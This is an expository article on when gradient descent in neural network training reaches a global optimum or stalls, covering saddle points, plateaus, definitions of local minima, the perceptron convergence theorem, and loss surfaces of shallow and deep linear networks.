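# Local minima in neural network training: when gradient descent reaches a global optimum and when it gets stuck

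## The loss surface, gradient descent, and what it means to be stuck

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for weights that make its outputs match a set of examples. Almost all training uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly makes the small change that lowers the error fastest. Each step uses only the slope at the current weights, so the search can stop, or nearly stop, at weights much worse than the best available. People have argued since the mid-1980s about how often this happens. The answer depends on the network, the data, the measure of error, and the definitions used. Seemingly minor differences in definition have led two papers to opposite conclusions about the same four-example problem.

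### The network and its error surface

The units of a layered network sit in rows. Input units hold the data, output units give the answer, and any units in between are "hidden", because the examples do not specify what they should compute. Every unit above the input row takes a weighted sum of the outputs $y_i$ of the units below it and passes the sum through an output function $f$:

$$x_j = b_j + \sum_i w_{ji}\,y_i, \qquad y_j = f(x_j).$$

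A linear unit has $f(x)=x$. The usual choice in the 1980s was the logistic function $f(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, a sigmoid (a smooth, S-shaped curve) that rises from 0 to 1. The number $b_j$ is the unit's bias. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) treats it as the weight on an extra input fixed at 1, so "the weights" can mean all the adjustable numbers.

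Their measure of error is the squared error, summed over examples $c$ and output units $j$, where $d$ is the desired output:

$$E = \tfrac12 \sum_c \sum_j (y_{j,c}-d_{j,c})^2.$$

The main alternative to squared error is cross-entropy, which for a target $d$ of 0 or 1 is $-d\ln y-(1-d)\ln(1-y)$. If the target is 1 and the network outputs 0.01, the squared error is about 0.49 and the cross-entropy is about 4.6. As the output approaches 0, the squared error approaches 0.5, while the cross-entropy grows without limit.

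When the training examples are held fixed, the error is a function of the weights alone, and its graph is called the loss surface, or error surface. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, pictures a space with one axis for each weight and a vertical axis for the error. For linear output units with no hidden units, the surface is a bowl with elliptical cross-sections, and gradient descent finds the minimum. Descent is no longer guaranteed to find the minimum once sigmoids and hidden units are added.

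Backpropagation and gradient descent do different jobs here. Backpropagation computes the slope. A forward pass works out every unit's output. A backward pass then starts from the output units, where $\partial E/\partial x_j=(y_j-d_j)f'(x_j)$ for each example, and applies the chain rule one layer at a time:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}} = y_i\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial y_i}=\sum_j w_{ji}\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}.$$

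Gradient descent uses the result to change each weight by $-\varepsilon\,\partial E/\partial w$, where the step size $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate. It does this either after a sweep through all the examples ("batch" learning) or after each one ("online"). Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, call backpropagation "just a way of implementing a gradient descent method". Much of the older literature uses "backpropagation" to mean both computing the gradient and descending it. In reports that backpropagation got stuck, the gradient was usually correct, but following it had led to a poor set of weights.

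### Minima, saddles and plateaus

A curve in a single weight shows most of the vocabulary. Take

$$E(w)=3w^4-4w^3-12w^2+32, \qquad E'(w)=12\,w\,(w+1)(w-2).$$

The critical points, where the slope is zero, are $w=-1$, $0$ and $2$. At $w=2$ the error is 0, the lowest anywhere, so this is the global minimum. At $w=-1$ the error is 27, and every small move raises it even though lower error exists elsewhere. Such a point is called a spurious, "bad" or "false" local minimum. Between these two minima, at $w=0$, the curve has a local maximum, where the error is 32.

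With very small steps, descent from any negative $w$ ends at $-1$, and from any positive $w$ at $2$. The set of starting points that lead to a minimum is called its basin of attraction. Larger steps can cross from one basin to the other. At $w=-3$ the slope is $-360$, so a single step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves $w$ to $0.6$, past the bad minimum and into the good basin. Gradient flow, the idealisation with infinitely small steps, cannot cross between basins.

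With two or more weights, the error can also have saddle points, which are critical points where some small changes raise the error and others lower it. *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) illustrates them with $x^2-y^2$, which curves up along $x$ and down along $y$. A saddle with a direction of negative curvature is called strict. The function $x^2-y^4$ also has a saddle at the origin, but its curvature along $y$ is zero there. Such a saddle is called flat, or degenerate.

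Gradient descent takes much longer to leave the saddle point of $x^2-y^4$ than that of $x^2-y^2$. If both runs start at $y=0.001$ with a learning rate of 0.1, each step on $x^2-y^2$ multiplies $y$ by 1.2, and $y$ reaches 1 after 38 steps. On $x^2-y^4$, reaching 1 takes about 1.25 million steps.

Descent that starts at exactly $y=0$ never leaves either saddle, but a random start has probability zero of landing there. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves this more generally. If a function is twice continuously differentiable and all its critical points are local minima or strict saddles, then descent from a random start, with a small enough constant step, almost surely converges to a local minimum or decreases the error toward minus infinity. The second outcome is impossible for squared error, which cannot go below zero. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016)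 extends the result to critical points that are not isolated from one another, provided descent converges.

For neural networks, I would not rely too heavily on almost-sure convergence to a local minimum. The minimum may be spurious, and the surface may have flat saddles. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) also cautions that "almost-sure convergence does not imply fast convergence".

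Gradient descent can be slow even far from any critical point. On a plateau, a nearly flat region of the loss surface, it moves so slowly that an observer may think it has reached a minimum. Sigmoid units readily produce plateaus because the logistic function's slope, $y(1-y)$, approaches zero as the output $y$ nears 0 or 1. Under squared error, a unit with target 1 and output 0.5 passes back a signal of size 0.125, while a unit with the same target and output 0.01 passes back only about 0.01, even though its error is much larger.

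### Two definitions that decide later disputes

A loss surface can have a flat region, like a level shelf cut into a hillside. A point in the middle of the shelf has the same error as all its neighbours. It is a local minimum under the standard definition, used in *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025), which requires only that no point in some neighbourhood have lower error. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) observes that such a point is also a local maximum by the same reasoning. Yet a path along the shelf leads to its edge, where the error begins to fall.

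Requiring all neighbours to be strictly higher rules out a flat shelf, but it can also rule out global minima, because networks often have continuous families of equally good weights. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, in *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface* (1994), found a three-dimensional region of zero error in the seven-dimensional weight space of one small network. Every point in that region is a global minimum, but none meets the strict definition because each has neighbours with the same error.

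A better fix is to apply the definition to sets. *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (2018) defines a closed and bounded set of points in weight space as a strict local minimum if every nearby point outside the set has higher error than the points inside. The flat floor of a valley, taken as a whole, meets this definition, but the shelf does not because the ground beyond its edge is lower. The paper calls such a set a "basin", which is different from a basin of attraction.

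The other ambiguity concerns infinity. Consider

$$E(w)=\frac{(w+1)^2}{w^2+1}.$$

The error curve has its only minimum at $w=-1$, where the error is 0, and a maximum of 2 at $w=1$. From any start to the right of 1, gradient flow moves right forever, and the error falls towards 1 without reaching it. Gradient flow therefore never reaches the minimum from these starts, even though the curve has no spurious local minimum. *Certifying the absence of spurious local minima at infinity* (2023) points out that the classical definition covers only finite points, then extends the set version to include minima at infinity.

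Real networks can also have local minima at infinity. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) constructs one by sending the biases of the last hidden layer to infinity. Every unit in that layer is then fully on for every example, so the network outputs a constant, and the best constant is the average of the targets. If the remaining weights are chosen suitably, any move back from infinity raises the error. This minimum is bad whenever the network could do better than a constant.

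Excluding infinite weights does not work well either, since good solutions can lie at infinity. A logistic unit outputs exactly 0 or 1 only with infinite weights, so Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, typically used targets of 0.1 and 0.9 instead.

Both ambiguities arise in the XOR problem, where a network must output 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, in *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network* (1999), used the "no lower neighbour" definition and found regions of local minima where hidden units saturate, meaning they are at the flat end of the sigmoid. Hamey, in *XOR has no local minima* (1998), studied paths by which training might escape and concluded that no local minima exist.

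### Separable classes and the perceptron rule

An older procedure, the perceptron learning rule, came with a guarantee for two linearly separable classes, meaning classes that a line, or in more dimensions a plane or hyperplane, divides without error. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, is a single unit that outputs the sign of its weighted sum, $+1$ or $-1$. The rule goes through the examples one at a time and changes the weights $w$ only when the perceptron makes a mistake. After a mistake on input $x$ with correct label $y$, it replaces $w$ with $w+yx$.

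The perceptron convergence theorem states that if the classes are separable, the rule makes only finitely many corrections and ends with weights that classify every example correctly, whatever the starting weights. Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, gave a proof short enough to retell, here in the version of Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, which starts from zero weights. Suppose no input is longer than $r$, and some unit vector $v$ separates the classes with margin $\rho$, so that $y(v\cdot x)\ge\rho$ for every example. Each correction raises $v\cdot w$ by at least $\rho$. It raises $\|w\|^2$ by at most $r^2$, because the rule acts only when $y(w\cdot x)\le 0$. After $M$ corrections,

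$$M\rho \;\le\; v\cdot w \;\le\; \|w\| \;\le\; r\sqrt{M}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M\le r^2/\rho^2.$$

The logical function AND is separable. If we code true and false as $+1$ and $-1$ and add a constant input of 1 for the bias, then $r^2=3$, the best margin has $\rho^2=1/3$, and the rule can make at most nine corrections. If it takes the inputs in the order $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and counts a sum of zero as a mistake, it makes three corrections and ends with a bias of $-1$ and two weights of 1.

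XOR is not linearly separable. With inputs of 0 and 1, the two patterns that should give a positive sum require $w_1+b>0$ and $w_2+b>0$, so $w_1+w_2+2b>0$. The other two require $b<0$ and $w_1+w_2+b<0$, so $w_1+w_2+2b<0$, which contradicts the first result.

The guarantee does not carry over to harder problems. As Hinton explains, the perceptron rule ignores the size of the error and moves the weights closer to every set of weights that would solve the task. If no such set exists, the rule may not settle on a reasonable compromise. With hidden units, the solutions no longer form a single convex region, so the rule has no single region to move the weights towards. Researchers therefore adopted gradient descent on the squared error for networks with hidden layers, but gradient descent can get stuck in these networks.

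### What people believed in the late 1980s

The inventors of the method were optimistic about local minima. In 1985, Rumelhart and colleagues reported as their main experimental result that local minima, an "apparently fatal problem", did not matter for many different tasks. A year later they conceded that gradient descent is not guaranteed to find a global minimum, but reported that it "very rarely gets stuck in poor local minima", and that this happened only in networks with just enough connections for the task. They suggested that a few extra connections add dimensions to the weight space, which provide paths around the barriers. All of this rested on simulations. Baldi and Hornik describe a general belief that gradient descent finds either global minima or local minima good enough for practice, and they note that no analytical result supported it.

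In *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, Sontag and Sussmann (1989) break the belief into three claims. The first is that bad minima have small domains of attraction. The second is that networks that end up in bad minima tend to classify correctly anyway. The third, which they call "folk knowledge", is that a network without hidden units has no spurious minima, by analogy with ordinary least squares. They reject all three as general claims but allow that real problems may not share the defects of mathematically constructed ones.

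Hinton gives a defensible version of the third part, which is that without hidden units, smooth increasing output functions create no bad minima *provided a perfect solution exists*. Along any straight path away from zero-error weights, the error on each example can only rise or stay level, so the total error cannot fall. But a perfect solution is a stronger requirement than separable classes. For example, a perceptron learns AND in a few corrections, but a single logistic unit with inputs of 0 and 1 and targets of 0.1 and 0.9 cannot reach zero error on it. The three "false" patterns require outputs of 0.1, which forces both input weights to zero, so the "true" pattern also gets 0.1.

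Each part of the folk belief answers a different question, and each network in the cases that follow needs all three answered separately:

1. Does the surface have spurious local minima?
2. Does descent from ordinary starting weights end in them?
3. Do the weights with the lowest loss classify the examples correctly?

A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. The curve $(w+1)^2/(w^2+1)$ has no spurious minimum at any finite point, yet descent fails to reach the global minimum from every start beyond $w=1$. The answer to the third question can be bad even when descent reaches a global minimum, because the loss measures distance from the targets, and a set of weights can reduce the total distance by leaving one example on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

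## A linear network with one hidden layer: a single optimum given by principal components

When every unit in a network is linear, two layers of weights multiply out to a single matrix, so a hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can compute. The error surface of a one-layer linear network is a bowl, but the hidden layer adds saddle points because the error then depends on products of the two layers' weights. Baldi and Hornik described this surface completely in 1989 and found many saddle points but no spurious local minima.

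### Four facts about the surface

Their network has $n$ inputs, $p$ hidden units and $n$ outputs, with $p\le n$. A $p\times n$ matrix $B$ holds the weights into the hidden layer, and an $n\times p$ matrix $A$ holds the weights out of it. An input $x_t$ with target $y_t$ produces the output $ABx_t$, and the error is

$$E(A,B)=\sum_t \|y_t-ABx_t\|^2 .$$

The units have no biases, but subtracting the means from the inputs and targets beforehand does the same job.

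Without a hidden layer, the best matrix would be the ordinary least-squares solution $L=\Sigma_{YX}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}$, where $\Sigma_{XX}=\sum_t x_tx_t^\top$ and $\Sigma_{YX}=\sum_t y_tx_t^\top$. A hidden layer of $p$ units reduces each input to $p$ numbers, so the outputs lie in a subspace of at most $p$ dimensions, and training determines which subspace.

The answer depends on the matrix $\Sigma=\Sigma_{YX}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\Sigma_{XY}$. Divided by the number of examples, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the least-squares predictions $Lx_t$. The eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_n$ of $\Sigma$ are perpendicular directions in output space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how much the predictions vary along $u_i$. Principal component analysis summarises data by the few directions along which they vary most, here the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Baldi and Hornik assume that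 $\Sigma_{XX}$ is invertible and that $\lambda_1>\dots>\lambda_n>0$.

Two of their four facts concern one layer at a time. With $A$ held fixed, $E$ is convex in $B$, and if the columns of $A$ are independent, the unique best choice is $B=(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top L$. With $B$ held fixed, $E$ is likewise convex in $A$. But $E$ is not convex in $A$ and $B$ together. The weights $(A,B)$ and $(-A,-B)$ compute the same map, and their midpoint is the network with all weights zero. If $(A,B)$ has lower error than the zero network, then $E$ is higher at the midpoint than at both ends, which is impossible for a convex function.

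The third fact gives the form of the map at any critical point. Substituting the best $B$ into the product gives $AB=P_AL$, where $P_A$ is the perpendicular projection onto the space spanned by the columns of $A$. The network therefore computes the least-squares prediction and projects it onto this subspace. $A$ must also be the best choice for $B$, which requires $AB\Sigma_{XX}B^\top=\Sigma_{YX}B^\top$. Multiplying on the right by $A^\top$ turns this into $P_A\Sigma P_A=\Sigma P_A$. The left side is symmetric, so the right side is too, and $P_A\Sigma=\Sigma P_A$. When the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are distinct, this requires the subspace to be spanned by eigenvectors of $\Sigma$.

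According to the fourth fact, each choice $I$ of $p$ of the $n$ eigenvectors corresponds to one family of critical points at which $A$ and $B$ have full rank $p$, and there are no other full-rank critical points. The error throughout the family is

$$E=\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{YY}-\sum_{i\in I}\lambda_i ,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{YY}=\sum_t\|y_t\|^2$ is the total squared size of the targets. Equivalently, the error is what least squares would leave anyway, plus the eigenvalues of the directions left out. Keeping the $p$ largest eigenvalues gives the lowest error.

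### Why every other choice is a saddle

Suppose the chosen set contains $u_j$ but leaves out some $u_k$ with $\lambda_k>\lambda_j$. Baldi and Hornik tilt the chosen direction slightly towards the better one, replacing $u_j$ with $(u_j+\varepsilon u_k)/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$ and adjusting $B$ to match. The error falls by

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}\,(\lambda_k-\lambda_j),$$

however small $\varepsilon$ is, so the point is not a local minimum. It is not a local maximum either, because changing $B$ alone raises the error. The size of the fall also matters for what comes later. A decrease proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ on a smooth path away from a critical point means negative curvature, so these saddles are strict.

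There are also critical points where $A$ has rank below $p$. Some combination of hidden units is then idle, meaning that a unit vector $v$ satisfies $Av=0$. Baldi and Hornik prove that these points are saddles: they change $B$ in the idle directions, which leaves the map as it was, and then use convexity in $A$ to lower the error. Their argument does not give the curvature, but a short calculation does. Add $\varepsilon\alpha\, gv^\top$ to $A$ and $(\varepsilon/\alpha)\,vz^\top$ to $B$, for some vectors $g$ and $z$ and a number $\alpha>0$. Up to terms of order $\varepsilon^3$, the error changes by

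$$\varepsilon^2\left[\alpha^2 c-2\,g^\top(\Sigma_{YX}-AB\,\Sigma_{XX})\,z\right],$$

where $c$ does not depend on $\alpha$ or $z$. The matrix in the round brackets is not zero, since $AB$ has too low a rank to equal $L$. Some $g$ and $z$ therefore make the second term negative, and a small enough $\alpha$ makes the whole bracket negative. These saddles are strict too.

A small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, shows all of this in numbers. Take two inputs, one hidden unit and four data points at $(\pm\sqrt{1.5},0)$ and $(0,\pm\sqrt{0.5})$. Since $y_t=x_t$, the least-squares map is the identity and $\Sigma=\Sigma_{XX}$ is the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1. With incoming weights $b_1,b_2$ and outgoing weights $a_1,a_2$, the error is

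$$E=3\left[(1-a_1b_1)^2+(a_2b_1)^2\right]+(a_1b_2)^2+(1-a_2b_2)^2 .$$

| Weights | What the network keeps | Error | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=b=(1,0)$ | the first axis | 1 | global minimum |
| $a=b=(0,1)$ | the second axis | 3 | saddle |
| $a=b=(0,0)$ | nothing | 4 | saddle |

Along the path $a=b=(\sin\theta,\cos\theta)$, the error is $3-2\sin^2\theta$. As $\theta$ increases from 0 to $\pi/2$, the error falls steadily from 3 at the middle row to 1 at the top row, so no barrier separates the two. Lengthening the outgoing weights at the saddle to $a=(0,1+s)$ raises the error to $3+s^2$. Starting from zero weights, setting $a=b=(\varepsilon,0)$ lowers the error by about $6\varepsilon^2$, and giving $a$ and $b$ opposite signs raises it by about the same amount.

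The number of saddles grows quickly with network size. With $n=10$ and $p=3$, there are 120 ways to choose three eigenvectors. One choice gives the optimal family, and the other 119 give families of full-rank saddles. Choices of two, one or no eigenvectors add 56 more critical maps of lower rank.

Baldi observed in *Linear Learning* that lower saddles are harder to leave because fewer directions lead down from them. In the ten-input case, a network that has kept eigenvectors 8, 9 and 10 can lower its error by swapping one of them for a better one in 21 ways. A network that has kept 1, 2 and 4 can do so only by swapping 4 for 3. This is only a tendency. The choice 1, 2, 7 allows four such swaps and the choice 2, 3, 4 allows three, yet the former has the lower error whenever $\lambda_1+\lambda_7>\lambda_3+\lambda_4$.

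### What the optimum determines

Baldi and Hornik call the minimum unique "up to equivalence". If $C$ is any invertible $p\times p$ matrix, then $(AC)(C^{-1}B)=AB$, so the weights $(AC,\,C^{-1}B)$ compute the same map as $(A,B)$ and have the same error. The optimal map is unique, but a continuous family of weights produces it, with nine dimensions when $p=3$, one for each entry of $C$.

A single hidden unit therefore need not compute a principal component. If $C$ is the identity, the hidden units of an optimal autoencoder output the coordinates $z_i=u_i^\top x$ of the input along the leading eigenvectors. Another $C$ mixes these coordinates. For example, two hidden units might compute $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$. Both then have variance $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/2$, so neither stands out as more important. Baldi and Hornik expected training to produce a rather random-looking $C$.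 They said this was why earlier simulations had not revealed the link to principal components, and why the hidden units seemed to contribute equally.

Bourlard and Kamp (1988) had already made the link to principal components in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*. They showed that linear algebra gives the best weights of an autoencoder directly, and that nonlinear hidden units do not improve on them. This is because, if the output units are linear, the outputs for all the examples form a matrix of rank at most $p$, whatever the hidden units do. No such matrix is closer to the data than the one given by singular value decomposition, the matrix factorisation behind principal component analysis. Sigmoid hidden units can get as close as desired to this optimum by staying near the middle of the sigmoid curve, where it is almost straight. Baldi and Hornik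 added a description of the rest of the error surface, which is needed to tell whether gradient descent can get stuck away from the best weights.

Reaching the global minimum also does not guarantee correct classification. Suppose a linear network has one input, a bias and one output, and the sign of the output gives the class. Inputs $-2$, $-1$ and $0$ have target $-1$, and inputs $1$ and $10$ have target $+1$. Any threshold between 0 and 1 separates the classes. The least-squares line is about $0.167x-0.468$, which is negative at $x=1$, so the global minimum misclassifies that example. The input at $10$ flattens the line because squared error penalizes a steeper line for overshooting that input's target.

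The absence of spurious minima also depends on every weight being free. Baldi considered networks in which some weights have prescribed values, such as zero for a missing connection. The problem stays convex with a single layer of weights, but for two layers he thought it reasonable to conjecture that local minima may arise. Such minima can indeed arise, even in a network with two free weights.

Let a hidden unit compute $h=bx_1+x_2$, and let the two outputs be $ah$ and $h$, so that the other two weights are fixed at 1. Train the network on two examples, input $(1,0)$ with target $(8,6)$ and input $(0,1)$ with target $(6,1)$. The error is

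$$E=(ab-8)^2+(a-6)^2+(b-6)^2 .$$

The global minimum is at $a=b=3$, with an error of 19. There is also a spurious local minimum at $a=b=-2$, where the gradient is zero, the curvature is positive in every direction, and the error is 144. Gradient flow ends there from any starting point with $a=b$ below $-1$. If all four weights were free, the same data would produce no spurious local minimum.

### Whether descent reaches the optimum

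Gradient descent could still stop at a saddle point on a surface without spurious minima. Baldi and Hornik acknowledged this possibility but, based on simulations, thought it unlikely. They added that programs usually update the weights after one or a few examples, so the steps do not follow the exact gradient.

Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, introduce the subject with a case small enough to follow by hand. One input, one hidden unit and one output, with a single example whose input and target are both 1, give

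$$G(v,w)=\tfrac12(1-vw)^2 .$$

The critical points are the origin, where the error is ½, and the hyperbola $vw=1$, where it is zero. The origin is a strict saddle, since moving to $(\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$ lowers the error and moving to $(\varepsilon,-\varepsilon)$ raises it. A descent step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $v$ by $\eta w(1-vw)$ and $w$ by $\eta v(1-vw)$. Adding and subtracting the two updates gives

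$$v+w\;\to\;(v+w)\,[1+\eta(1-vw)],\qquad v-w\;\to\;(v-w)\,[1-\eta(1-vw)] .$$

If $v+w$ starts at exactly zero, it stays zero, and gradient descent with small steps converges to the saddle. From any other start, $v+w$ grows near the origin, so the weights move away from the saddle. With a learning rate of 0.1, this growth is about 10% a step, so starting ten times closer to the line $v+w=0$ adds about 24 steps.

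Lejay and colleagues point out that $v^2-w^2$ stays constant under gradient flow, so the starting weights determine which of the equivalent minima the flow reaches. From $(0.1,0)$ the flow ends very close to $(1,1)$. From $(2,0)$ it ends near $(2.06,0.49)$, where the network computes the same map but the two layers' weights differ more in size.

For larger networks, the theorem on strict saddles in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* does not apply. It assumes that the curvature of the loss is bounded over the whole weight space, that the step is smaller than the inverse of that bound, and that there are at most countably many saddles. The error of a linear network with one hidden layer is a polynomial of degree four in the weights, so its curvature is unbounded. Its saddles also form continuous families because of the matrix $C$, so there are uncountably many of them.

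*Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* removes both obstacles, since it also covers connected families of saddles and needs bounded curvature only within an open convex region that descent never leaves. The theorem does not supply the region. For the scalar surface one can check that a tilted rectangle works: for any $S$ and a small enough learning rate, weights that satisfy

$$|v-w|<S \quad\text{and}\quad |v+w|<\sqrt{S^2+4}$$

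continue to satisfy both conditions after every step. Bounded descent on a polynomial always converges to some critical point. From almost every start in the rectangle, then, it converges to a global minimum. Since $S$ can be as large as desired, this covers any bounded set of starting weights, although a larger set calls for smaller steps.

*First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee and Simchowitz, 2017) extends the result that gradient descent almost always avoids saddle points to several related methods, including block coordinate descent, which updates one group of weights at a time.

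Baldi and Hornik had proposed alternating between the layers more directly, by solving exactly for the best $B$ given $A$, then for the best $A$ given $B$, and so on. Their formulas imply that each round multiplies the column space of $A$ by $\Sigma$. This is the power method, a classical way to compute leading eigenvectors. In the autoencoder with eigenvalues 3 and 1, each round triples the first component relative to the second. If the first component starts at a thousandth of the size of the second, it is more than twice the size of the second after seven rounds.

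Baldi warned that a shortcut for autoencoders, which takes a gradient step for $A$ and then sets $B=A^\top$, cannot escape once it has learned an eigenvector other than the leading ones. This is true if the weights have exactly zero component along the missing direction. In the small autoencoder, any nonzero component along the first axis grows by a factor of about $1+2\eta$ per step near the saddle, where $\eta$ is the learning rate in his version of the update, so the saddle only delays the algorithm.

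### How long the escape can take

In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017), Du, Lee and colleagues constructed a smooth function of $d$ variables on which gradient descent passes close to $d$ saddles in turn before it reaches a minimum. If the starting point is chosen uniformly at random from the cube $[-1,1]^d$, the number of steps grows exponentially with $d$.

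The delay grows from one saddle to the next because the longer descent spends near a saddle, the closer it gets to the path that leads straight into the next one. Their simplest illustration is $x_1^2-x_2^2$ with a learning rate of ¼, where each step halves $x_1$ and multiplies $x_2$ by 1.5. Suppose that at every saddle in a chain, the coordinate needed to escape the next saddle halves at each step, then is multiplied by 1.5 at each step once descent reaches that saddle. If one escape takes $t$ steps, the next takes about $t\ln2/\ln1.5\approx1.7t$. Ten saddles later, an escape takes more than 200 times as long as the first.

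Small random perturbations remove the problem. Du and colleagues compared plain descent with a version that adds a random displacement whenever the gradient is small and it has not added one recently. The perturbed version spends about the same time at each saddle, and the total grows only polynomially with $d$. Plain descent can take exponential time to escape even on a function of two variables, as Zuo (2020) showed in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*.

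The small autoencoder shows why the same delay need not occur in linear networks, whose errors are not functions of this kind. The construction requires a component of the weights to shrink, but near zero weights both components grow under gradient flow, the first like $e^{6t}$ and the second like $e^{2t}$. The better direction therefore usually dominates before the weights get close to the saddle at error 3. To pass close to that saddle, a start whose second component is about 0.1 needs a first component below roughly $0.1^3=0.001$. Most random starts fall outside this band, though a smaller gap between the eigenvalues would widen it.

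### Fewer assumptions, and an experiment

Ordinary classification data violate Baldi and Hornik's conditions, which they regarded as harmless because random matrices satisfy them with probability one. If a network has one output per class, with target 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the targets of every example add up to 1. Subtracting the means makes them add up to 0, so the predictions do not vary along the direction $(1,\dots,1)$, and $\Sigma$ has a zero eigenvalue. Equal eigenvalues can make even the optimal map non-unique. For example, if the autoencoder's covariance matrix had entries 1 and 1 instead of 3 and 1, every direction would be equally good.

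Lejay and colleagues drop the requirements that the eigenvalues be distinct and positive, and they allow different numbers of inputs and outputs. They require only that no input be a linear combination of the others, which is equivalent to $\Sigma_{XX}$ being invertible. They prove that every critical point is then either a global minimum or a saddle from which a path of decreasing error leads to a global minimum. Their theorem also covers networks with more hidden layers, for which Baldi and Hornik had stated their result without proof.

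The proof follows what Baldi and Hornik call the critical thalweg, after the geographers' word for the line along the bottom of a valley. In their notation, it consists of all maps of the form $PL$, where $P$ projects onto any subspace the hidden layer allows, whether or not eigenvectors span it. The network computes these maps when its first layer is the best possible for its second. All critical points lie on the thalweg, and the error along it is $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{YY}-\operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma)$, apart from a factor of ½ in their definition. Rotating the subspace towards eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues lowers the error while keeping the map on the thalweg. The rotation from error 3 to error 1 in the small autoencoder follows such a path.

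Lejay and colleagues also tested where gradient descent goes. They trained networks with 300 inputs, 200 hidden units and 250 outputs on random data from four distributions, with targets equal to the inputs plus noise. They averaged the results over 50 runs of 2,000 steps each. Descent got near the valley floor, and the error then kept falling, but more slowly. No run reached a critical point other than a minimum.

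These runs support the view that saddles do not trap gradient descent, but they do not show that it reaches the optimum. Over the last 20 steps, the average size of the gradient in each layer was still between 20 and 50, depending on the data. The networks accounted for 77% to 91% of the squared size of the targets. Lejay and colleagues do not report the highest share attainable, so the distance to the global minimum is unknown.

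## Deeper linear networks: no bad minima, but saddles that slow descent

A linear network with $L$ weight matrices computes $W_LW_{L-1}\cdots W_1x$, which is still a single matrix applied to the input. Baldi and Hornik proved their result for $L=2$ and wrote, without proof, that its main features "hold true in the case of linear networks with several hidden layers". The claim about local minima was proved for squared error in 2016. With three or more matrices, however, some saddles are flat, and descent that starts near one can take a very long time to leave.

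### Why collapsing the layers is not a proof

In *Linear Learning*, Baldi had sketched an argument that splits the network at its narrowest hidden layer, then multiplies the matrices above the split into one matrix $A$ and those below it into another, $B$. The deep network can represent exactly the same maps as a network with one hidden layer of that width, so one might expect it to have the same minima.

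*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) showed that this reasoning is incomplete. It gives an example in which the entries of three matrices depend on a single number $w$, and their product is $2w^2+w^3$. This product can take any real value, just as a single number $a$ can. If the target is $-1$, the error $(a+1)^2$ has one minimum, but $(2w^2+w^3+1)^2$ also has a spurious one at $w=0$. Small changes to $w$ in either direction make the product positive and so move it further from the target, even though the error reaches zero near $w=-2.21$. The example ties the weights of different layers together, which an ordinary network does not do. A valid proof therefore has to use the fact that the weights can vary independently, not only the set of maps they can produce.

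Kawaguchi proves that, for linear networks of any depth and any layer widths trained with squared error, every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle. In the notation of the previous section, he assumes that $\Sigma_{XX}$ is invertible, that $\Sigma_{YX}$ has full rank, that there are no more outputs than inputs, and that the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are distinct. The result describes only the shape of the loss surface. Because depth adds no new maps, the best map is the same as for a network with a single hidden layer as wide as the deep network's narrowest hidden layer, and it misclassifies the same examples, if any.

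### A shorter proof: perturb, then reduce to one matrix

Lu and Kawaguchi (2017) gave a simpler proof in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*. They compared training the deep network with finding a single matrix $R$ that minimises $\|RX-Y\|^2$, where the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and targets. $R$ must have rank at most $r$, the width of the narrowest layer, counting the input and output layers.

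However, small changes to the weights may not reach every nearby matrix $R$. Suppose a network has one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, with an incoming weight of 0 and outgoing weights $(1,0)$, so the product is zero. Small changes to the weights turn the product into $w(1+\alpha,\beta)$ with $w$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ all small, which points nearly along the first output axis. They cannot produce $(0,\,0.001)$, even though it is close to zero. In principle, the weights could therefore be at a local minimum even if the loss can be lowered by a small change to the product matrix.

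This can only happen when the product has rank below $r$, and the first half of the proof shows how to restore the rank. If all the matrices except one are held fixed at a local minimum, the error is a convex quadratic function of the remaining matrix, so its minimisers form a single point or a flat set such as a line or plane. Lu and Kawaguchi show that this set contains a matrix of full rank. Moving the remaining matrix slightly towards it, within the set, gives that matrix full rank without changing the error. The new weights are still a local minimum because they lie inside the neighbourhood where nothing had lower error. Repeating this step through the layers raises the product to rank $r$. Small changes to the weights can then reach every nearby matrix of rank at most $r$, so the product is a local minimum of the single-matrix problem.

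The second half shows that the single-matrix problem has no spurious minima, using much the same rotation towards stronger directions as Baldi and Hornik.

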